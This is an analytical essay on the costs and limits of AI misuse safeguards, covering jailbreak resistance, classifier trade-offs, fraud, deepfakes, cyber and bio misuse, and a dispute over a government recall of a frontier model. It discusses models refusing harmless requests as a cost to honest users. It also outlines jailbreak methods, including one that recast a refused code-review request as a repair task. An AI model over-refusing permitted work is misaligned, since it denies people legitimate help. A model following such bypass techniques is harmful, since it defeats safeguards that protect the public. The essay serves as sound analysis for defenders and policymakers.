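| Honest requests blocked | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 14% | 0.9% |

Even at the high threshold, most of the blocked requests are honest, because honest requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1. Lowering the threshold stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 9,500 more honest ones, or about 633 for each additional harmful request stopped. If blocking an honest request does $1 of damage, the low threshold is worthwhile only if a missed harmful request does more than $633 of harm on average. A phishing email probably doesn't, but help with a biological weapon might do far more, so it makes sense to be stricter about biology than about email. A developer that bore all of the $1 in damage but only a tenth of the harm would keep the high threshold unless a missed harmful request did more than $6,330 of harm on average.

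Attackers can also try again. An attacker with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Developers therefore look for accounts with repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing, argues that somebody making a weapon would probably need help with many separate steps, so frequent refusals or bans would slow them considerably.

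### Cheaper and more accurate classifiers

A better classifier can miss fewer attacks without blocking more honest requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system that Anthropic trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successor, reports that the earlier system added 23 percent to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

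The new system saves computing by checking every exchange with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity, and passing only about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it flagged 0.05 percent of requests. It needed 3.5 percent as much computing as Anthropic's rebuilt version of the earlier system. If that version also added 23 percent to the computing needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1 percent.

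The fall in false positives is less impressive than it looks, because the rebuilt version of the earlier system refused only 0.073 percent of traffic and two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. Most of the improvement was a reduction in the computing required.

Anthropic also paid people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from an unprotected model. Testers made 695,000 attempts against the earlier system and found 13 methods that worked on more than five of the questions. They made 198,000 attempts against the new system, over about 1,700 hours, and found one. No method worked on all eight.

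This is encouraging, but chance could explain some of it. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the old one, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find one such method or none about 12 percent of the time. The paid testers had found no universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

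A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74 percent of a set of difficult science questions right, but 49 percent under one jailbreak and 32 percent under another. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may get bad advice. Developers can't rely on this, because OpenAI found a jailbreak that barely affected GPT-5.6's hacking ability. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it.

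### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. A defence can stop everything on the list and still fail against an attack that isn't on it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against *adaptive* attackers, who study a defence and change their approach until something works. Some of the attacks came from automated search and others from an online competition with more than 500 participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. For example, a standard list of attacks got past two prompt-injection defences as little as 1 percent of the time, but an automated search tailored to them succeeded over 95 percent of the time.

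These results are strong evidence that a low score on a fixed test means little. They are weaker evidence about whether jailbreaks resemble fraud, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how little would have been enough. They also tested each defence on its own, whereas a commercial model may combine several.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

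The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. It tested the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second model's took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. At $200 an hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, the price of the expert's time rose from about $33 to more than $1,400. That is a large improvement, but a terrorist group could still afford it if it could find the expert.

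AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. The strength of safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the developer had put into them. This supports the comparison with fraud, at least over the range of effort developers have tried so far.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared four models using 1,000 random combinations of widely available jailbreaking methods and 500 combinations guided by experts (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The last column gives the estimated cost of finding a universal attack by random search.

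| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues' *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology", because other developers already use defences against every kind of attack that worked. This is convincing for Grok and Gemini. But the paper doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI have solved the problem, because its tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and Nasr and colleagues had already shown how much difference such attacks make.

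AISI's more recent tests did include determined experts. The Decoder reported that they took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. They also found universal hacking jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security vendor Penligent's account of the system card. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the experts reported, which may be partly why FAR.AI found none afterwards.

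These hours aren't directly comparable with the 7 hours from 2025, so they don't show that progress has stopped. The later tests covered hacking, which is harder to police than biology because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers. In testing GPT-5.6, AISI's experts could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, which a criminal can't do. But the results do show that experts could still find universal jailbreaks after a very large effort by the developer. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for them automatically, which would cost at least $700,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. The best jailbreak from this search initially let an attacker complete 10 percent of the hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

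Results from November 2026 still differ between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical weapon at 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon for an even chance of at least one success. One success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, and the developer might ban the account before then.

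### Who pays for safeguards

False positives mostly hurt users with honest reasons for asking about dangerous subjects. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models, and that they could get in the way of legitimate users. It let those users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It also runs programmes that give vetted security researchers and biologists more freedom, but vetting takes work, and a student or a volunteer programmer may not qualify.

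Better training can reduce these refusals. On a difficult test without the classifiers, GPT-5.4 refused 30 percent of harmless requests about advanced biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1 percent. Over the same period, unsafe answers to the most serious harmful requests rose from about 4 percent to 6 percent. OpenAI accepted a few more missed attacks in exchange for far fewer false positives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's next major model, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones.

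The developer pays for the extra computing and may raise its prices to cover it. This cost has fallen sharply for Anthropic's classifiers, but other checks can still be expensive. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's use of tools has a "significant compute cost", although that system looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than by its users.

Investigating jailbreaks also requires records. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days so it can study and stop attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm or hospital may not want another company to hold its confidential documents for a month.

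Testing safeguards can also delay a release. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before offering even a limited preview on 26 June 2026, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Four private firms began testing on 3 June and continued for more than a month. The developer loses sales during a delay, and honest users wait longer for a better model.

Competition gives developers a reason to reduce all these drawbacks of safeguards, but much less reason to reduce missed attacks. A customer notices a refusal immediately and can try a rival's model, but will probably never learn that a stranger used the developer's model to write a scam. The developer can win that customer back in two ways that look the same to the customer. It can build a more accurate classifier, which is good for everyone, or raise the threshold for blocking requests, which exposes more people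 to scams.

Public rankings may help buyers tell models apart. On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so that a model can't rank highest by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Those are the easiest cases, and the index will be more informative when it covers requests that could have either an honest or a harmful purpose.

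A model with strict safeguards can still compete on quality. F5 (2026), a security vendor, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for both security and capability in August, even though Anthropic says many users had complained about the model's safeguards. The developer of the best model risks less by being strict than a developer in third place does, because customers who leave the best model have to accept a worse one.

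### What open-weight models make possible

Attackers can switch models, so a developer's safeguards deny them only what its model can do better than the best poorly protected alternative. Even if every company matched the strongest safeguards, attackers could still use open-weight models.

AISI reports that removing an open-weight model's safeguards is cheap, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. F5 reported in August 2026 that the gap in capability was narrowing.

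Safeguards on the best models can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably can't prevent it. AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer" and thinks defenders can use it to prepare, though its value depends on whether they do.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new capability lets criminals do $50 million of damage a month until defenders adapt, which takes a year of work. If criminals get the capability at once, they do $600 million of damage. If safeguards hold them off for six months and defenders start work immediately, the damage falls to $300 million. But if defenders wait until the attacks begin, the damage is still $600 million and starts six months later. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three months, the delay would save at most $150 million.

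Mozilla, which used early access to a stronger model to repair Firefox, could fix a lot during a six-month delay, but a small project with no paid staff and a backlog of repairs could fix much less. If Miessler is right that people improve security only after a bad breach, many defenders will waste the time. Someone who agrees with him should therefore value safeguards on the best models less than AISI does, even if both agree on how well the safeguards work.

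### Money, research or neither

Spending more would fix much of what is wrong with the weakest closed models. Their developers could copy defences that rivals already use, and the computing cost of running a good classifier has fallen so far that it is no longer much of an excuse for not having one.

Making even today's best safeguards reliable will probably take research. Nobody has shown how to build a general-purpose model that experts can't jailbreak, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. Developers don't need perfect resistance to make jailbreaks a tolerable problem, as fraud is, but they do need the effort of finding a jailbreak to keep rising faster than what attackers gain from it, without making models refuse honest requests more often.

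Neither will do much about open-weight models if anyone can remove the safeguards. Research might eventually help here too. AISI cites early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of a model's training data can keep it from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones. It isn't clear how precisely this works, or whether an attacker could teach the model the missing material.

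One experiment could settle much of the disagreement about closed models. The same team would try to find universal jailbreaks for each new generation, using the same questions, with the same information about the safeguards and permission to adapt its attacks. The team would record its full cost, including any AI models it used, because expert hours could be misleading if attacks are automated. The developer would have to keep the false positive rate fixed, since a model that refuses more is harder to jailbreak. If the cost rose from thousands of dollars to millions over several generations, jailbreaks would look like fraud. If it stayed in the thousands while spending on safeguards multiplied, they would look like a defect that developers don't know how to fix.

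## Whether losses from AI misuse are bounded and can be counted

Banks can tolerate card fraud partly because its losses are frequent, individually small and usually reversible for the cardholder, and because the industry can count them to a tenth of a cent per $100. A bank can therefore set a fraud budget and notice when losses exceed it. The different kinds of harm from AI misuse vary widely in how far they share these properties.

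| Harm | Typical case | Worst single case | Can anyone undo it? | What people count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Tens of dollars | The card's credit limit | Usually, for the cardholder | Losses per $100 spent |
| AI-assisted scams | Thousands of dollars or more | A victim's life savings | Sometimes, if the victim acts fast | Complaints |
| Sexual deepfakes | Little or no money | No ceiling in money terms | Rarely | Survey answers, website visits |
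| Influence campaigns | Few readers | Perhaps a close election | Partly, with corrections | Campaigns exposed |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | One organisation's data | Thousands of organisations at once | Lost files yes, leaked data no | Banned accounts, complaints |
| Biological weapons | No typical case | An epidemic | No | Almost nothing |

### Scams

Scams are the closest of these to card fraud. The best figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which adds up complaints people filed with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion lost in all complaints. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently, or to make videos of celebrities endorsing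 a fake investment.

These losses are substantial for the victims. The average AI-related investment complaint involved about $145,000, while the average fraudulent card payment in Europe was €76. But a victim's wealth limits how much each scam can take, so no single scam can ruin a country.

The $893 million could be far too low. It includes $632 million from investment scams, while losses to investment scams of all kinds came to $8.6 billion. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The gap alone doesn't show this, because criminals ran the same scams before chatbots existed. But if AI played a part in half of all investment fraud, the figure for those scams would be $4.3 billion. The count can also be too high, since a victim who mentions a fake video might have sent the money without it. The FBI didn't record AI-related complaints as a category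 in 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't show how fast the losses are growing.

Victims seldom get their money back as easily as cardholders do. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases and froze 58 percent of it, or $679 million. That amount equals only about 3 percent of the losses in all complaints. Almost three quarters of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, which has no issuing bank to reverse a payment.

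### Why there is no misuse rate

Nobody appears to publish a rate for AI misuse comparable to the card industry's losses per $100. Developers know how many requests their models receive but not how many of the answers led to harm, and victims usually can't tell which model, if any, the criminal used.

Developers publish some counts of misuse. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A count like this rises when misuse increases, but also when the developer gets better at finding it. Suppose 2,000 people misuse a model each year. If the developer catches 20 percent of them one year and 40 percent the next, its bans double from 400 to 800 even though misuse hasn't changed. The share of requests that a classifier blocks doesn't measure the rate of misuse either, because the classifier blocks some honest requests and misses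 some harmful ones.

Some misuse also takes place on honest customers' accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to its AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer's records would at first have shown that activity as a paying customer's. Nobody keeps central records of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

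A developer could estimate the rate of common kinds of misuse by having people read a random sample of conversations. If 20 out of 100,000 were harmful, the rate would be about 0.02 percent, give or take half of that. Sampling would be very useful for measuring scams, though it raises privacy problems and wouldn't show how much money anyone lost. It would be useless for biological weapons, because if one conversation in a billion helped somebody build one, a sample of 100,000 would almost certainly miss it.

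### Influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two covert campaigns that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors under those names. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The Iranian operators also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, but the comments drew few likes, views or replies.

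This difference seems common. Graphika, which sells analysis of such campaigns, also found in *Cheap Tricks* that mass-produced AI content got minimal engagement, judging by publicly visible figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns in two and a half years and found that campaigns that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than ones that relied on fake accounts.

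OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. It put the Iranian comments in category 2, the Iranian articles in category 4 and the Russian campaign in category 5, the highest it has given any campaign it has disrupted. In one case, the Russian operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email telling them to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted.

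It would be very hard to put a price on that. The scale measures how far a story travelled, not whether it changed anybody's mind. The operators' own reports are poor evidence, because OpenAI found operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to AI. The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

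The visible harm from AI-assisted propaganda looks modest so far, but the counts come from companies that can see only their own users. Most campaigns reach almost nobody, but a few reach newspapers, so the average campaign is a poor guide to what the most successful one could do.

### Cyberattacks

Official figures for AI-assisted cyberattacks are much less reliable than those for scams. In 2025 the FBI received 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI and recorded no losses from them. This is almost certainly a result of how the FBI counts. Its ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, wages, files, equipment and the cost of hiring outside experts, and some victims report no loss. By this method, all ransomware reported to the FBI cost $32 million, less than a large company might lose from a single attack.

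Anthropic's September 2026 report gives a better idea of what attackers do with AI, but not of how often they do it. It is one vendor's account of misuse of its own product, and it covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found.

Some of the cases were large. One group of suspected Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into companies that supply software to other businesses. One break-in gave them data from about 200 of the supplier's customers, and another from thousands. They also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

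A break-in at a shared supplier is dangerous because the customers' losses aren't independent. A thief who steals one card number learns nothing about the next cardholder's number, but an attacker inside a supplier may be able to reach every customer with the same stolen credentials. Losses can then spread from one company to thousands in a day.

Defenders have usually limited such damage by identifying an attacker's malware once and then blocking it everywhere. The Russian group weakened this defence by using AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Anthropic concludes that attackers may, at least in theory, now adapt faster than defenders.

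### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses are *heavy-tailed* when a few rare events account for most of the total, so past averages are a poor guide to future losses.

Suppose criminals commit an average of 1,000 frauds a day and steal $1,000 each time, for a total of $365 million a year. If the frauds are independent and their number varies only by chance, the yearly total will rarely differ from this by more than about $1.2 million, or a third of 1 percent. One year's records are therefore almost all a bank needs to estimate its expected losses.

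An event that costs $1 trillion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year would cost $1 billion a year on average, nearly three times as much as the frauds. But there is a 99 percent chance that ten years of records would contain no such event, in which case an analyst relying on them would estimate its average cost at zero.

Those ten years without an event rule out very little. If the yearly chance were 26 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no event in ten years. By the usual statistical standard, the records would be consistent with any yearly chance from zero to about 26 percent, and so with an average cost anywhere from nothing to $260 billion a year. AI makes the estimate harder still, because ten years of records would mostly describe models that nobody uses any more.

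Many real losses lie between these extremes. One standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. The largest 1 percent of events account for a share of 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of the total loss, which is about 5 percent when α is 3 and about 66 percent when α is 1.1. Counting ordinary cases therefore works well in the first case but misses most of the loss in the second. Nobody has the data to estimate α for AI misuse as a whole.

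Card systems also have this problem to some extent. A 2012 Chicago Fed study discussed the risk of rare, very large losses in them. Credit limits don't restrict how many card numbers a thief can steal at once.

When losses have a heavy tail, small disagreements about probability matter more than counting losses carefully. If the trillion-dollar event has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, it costs $10 billion a year on average, far more than all the AI-related losses in the FBI's report. At 1 in 100,000, the average is $10 million, and a government could reasonably worry about scams first.

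### Whether models make biological attacks more likely

Most of the argument over the most extreme losses is about biological weapons. The worry is that many more people would like to cause an epidemic than know how to, and that a model could teach the others. Anthropic lists biological misuse among the activity it disrupted, so some people do attempt it.

The UK AI Security Institute's trends report found that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. That is strong evidence that models help with planning, but carrying out a plan also takes physical laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text.

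Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, some with AI models and the internet and others with the internet alone. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

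This is the best evidence for the view that other bottlenecks limit the danger, but it doesn't show that models give no help. Only about nine people finished the core tasks, too few to reveal a moderate benefit. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable.

The more bottlenecks AI can loosen, the less they protect us. If an attack requires five steps and a novice has a 10 percent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. If AI raises the chance to 50 percent for one step, the overall chance becomes 1 in 20,000, and if it does so for two steps, 1 in 4,000. But if the attacker can't get an essential material, the chance is zero however good the model is. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want defences to concentrate on materials.

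People who think at least one step toward a biological attack will stay almost impossible will conclude that extreme losses are very unlikely and that safeguards on biology may do more harm than good. Those who expect models to get better at coaching people through laboratory work will think the trial shows only what was true in 2025. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models, and with more participants, would do more to settle the disagreement than waiting for an attack.

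Anthropic's cases show that models help with hacking, so the main dispute is about how large the damage could get. Anthropic writes that single operators have sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control electric car charging at the homes of an energy company's customers, and somebody who controlled enough chargers might be able to disturb a power grid. But the affiliates wanted data to sell or use for extortion, and people still chose the targets. An attacker who wanted to wreck a country's infrastructure would have to get into many different systems and defeat attempts to restore them. Preparing for recovery, as Odlyzko advises, would reduce the damage from such an attack.

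### Harm that money does not undo

Some AI misuse causes severe harm but almost no financial loss. In 2025 the FBI received 214 complaints that mentioned AI and involved crimes against children. Their recorded losses totaled $9,866, or about $46 per complaint. These crimes would fall near the bottom if kinds of misuse were ranked by money lost.

Sexual deepfakes are the most common example of AI misuse whose harm can't be reversed. A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Deleting the fake from one website doesn't delete the copies or make the victim's classmates forget seeing it. Compensation may help the victim, but it can't restore what they had before, as a refund can for a victim of fraud.

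These harms are frequent, but the available figures measure them only indirectly. Euronews (2026) reports that people have downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times, and that 99 percent of incidents involved women. Download counts don't show how many people were harmed, since one person may install several apps and never use them while another makes hundreds of images. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that Germany has no reliable data on gender-based violence online.

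Surveys come closer to measuring a rate. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, a peer-reviewed 2024 paper by Umbach and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2 percent said they had been victims of such imagery. Respondents could report only what they knew about, and someone whose picture circulates in a private group may never find out.

### The EU bans nudification apps

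The European Union has stopped tolerating AI nudification tools, at least in law. Previously, according to Euronews, EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, so the European Commission could investigate X over its chatbot Grok. But Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that a separate nudification app can fall outside the act's scope.

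Euronews reported that Grok had generated millions of sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. On 7 May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on a ban on nudification apps, which they described as a moral and legal "red line". The ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes part of the AI Act's ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

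Besides banning apps made for this purpose, the EU forbids companies to put an AI system on its market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives abuse detection as an example. The law therefore requires general chatbots to have safeguards against this kind of misuse. The word "reasonable" suggests that a developer won't break the law every time somebody finds a jailbreak, so the EU probably still tolerates some failures, even though it no longer tolerates missing safeguards.

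The law had little visible effect on its first day. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still available in the EU that afternoon, and only one, which came under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Together the leading sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU.

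It is too early to call the ban a failure, but it will probably work better on some companies than on others. A large AI developer has European revenue to lose and can add safeguards. An anonymous website run from outside the EU may ignore a fine it could never pay, much as spammers with botnets ignored the CAN-SPAM Act. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they stop these tools from spreading. If most users find the tools through app stores and advertisements, those three companies may be the closest equivalent to the banks that handled payments for spam. Users who already know a site's address, or who run an open-weight model at home, would be much harder to stop.

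## The Fable 5 recall and the ranking of jailbreaks by severity

The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect almost seven months after lawmakers agreed on it. The US government acted much faster in June 2026, after researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. It forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release. The government and Anthropic then argued about how serious the jailbreak was, with no accepted way to measure it.

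### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Only a small group of trusted organisations got Mythos, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. In April Anthropic had judged a similar model too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release, but in June it wrote that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

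Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. The company also gave the classifiers a wide "safety margin", so they block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers therefore unblocks requests inside the margin, but not the dangerous ones beyond it.

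Researchers at Amazon soon got past the classifiers. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes how they gave Fable software with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, a manual process that took several steps. Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts overlap, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it still works.

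On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called the order a significant new use of export control powers.

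### Whether it was a serious jailbreak

White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's side the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks said the government then acted reluctantly and would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

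Anthropic had already objected on the day of the order. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It warned that recalling models for jailbreaks this minor would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models also found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

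Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's paper. She denied that it described a jailbreak. Programmers need models to repair code, explain the repair and test it, and she argued that removing this ability would make a model worse at defence. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*.

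The government still had a reasonable case for concern. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable might be nearly as dangerous as Mythos, and the easy flaws in Amazon's test might matter less than the method used to find them. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this argument to worrying about a bear that has left its cage, even if it has only eaten two flowers so far.

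The post rejects the argument but suggests a fair way to test it. Researchers would take real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos can exploit but weaker models can't. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would use Amazon's technique to try to exploit it with Fable, while others tried with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If only the person using Fable succeeded, the jailbreak would be serious. Anthropic's published comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it showed that the demonstration was harmless but not that the technique would be on harder problems.

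On the public evidence, Anthropic and Moussouris have the better argument about this jailbreak. *The Once and Future Fable 3* calls the government's reasoning nonsense but argues that Anthropic should still have withdrawn Fable first and contested the request afterwards, because a later request might be better founded. This seems right if the withdrawal is brief and the government has to show its evidence promptly. Otherwise, an official could keep any model off the market just by calling it dangerous.

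Accounts differ on Amazon's part in the recall. Press reports said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the White House about the jailbreak. *The Once and Future Fable 3* cites a *Financial Times* report that he discussed only broader concerns about AI. It also cites an anonymous source who said the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want a recall.

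### How the two sides settled

Officials initially wanted Anthropic to make Fable's guardrails impossible to bypass, according to a WIRED report summarised in The Executive Brief's *White House tells Anthropic to block jailbreaks for Fable 5 release*. Security experts told WIRED that nobody could do this. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be an "attitude fix".

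On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day. A few days earlier, according to *The Once and Future Fable 4*, the policy analyst Dean Ball had guessed that the dispute was holding up public releases across the American industry, though he added that development could continue and might even go faster.

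The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, and this one did, at least to some extent.

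The security benefit is less clear. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. Someone looking for those vulnerabilities can therefore probably still find them. The classifier may do more to stop people from finding harder vulnerabilities that only Fable could find, if Amazon's technique would have worked on them.

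Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. The German broadcaster DW reports that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

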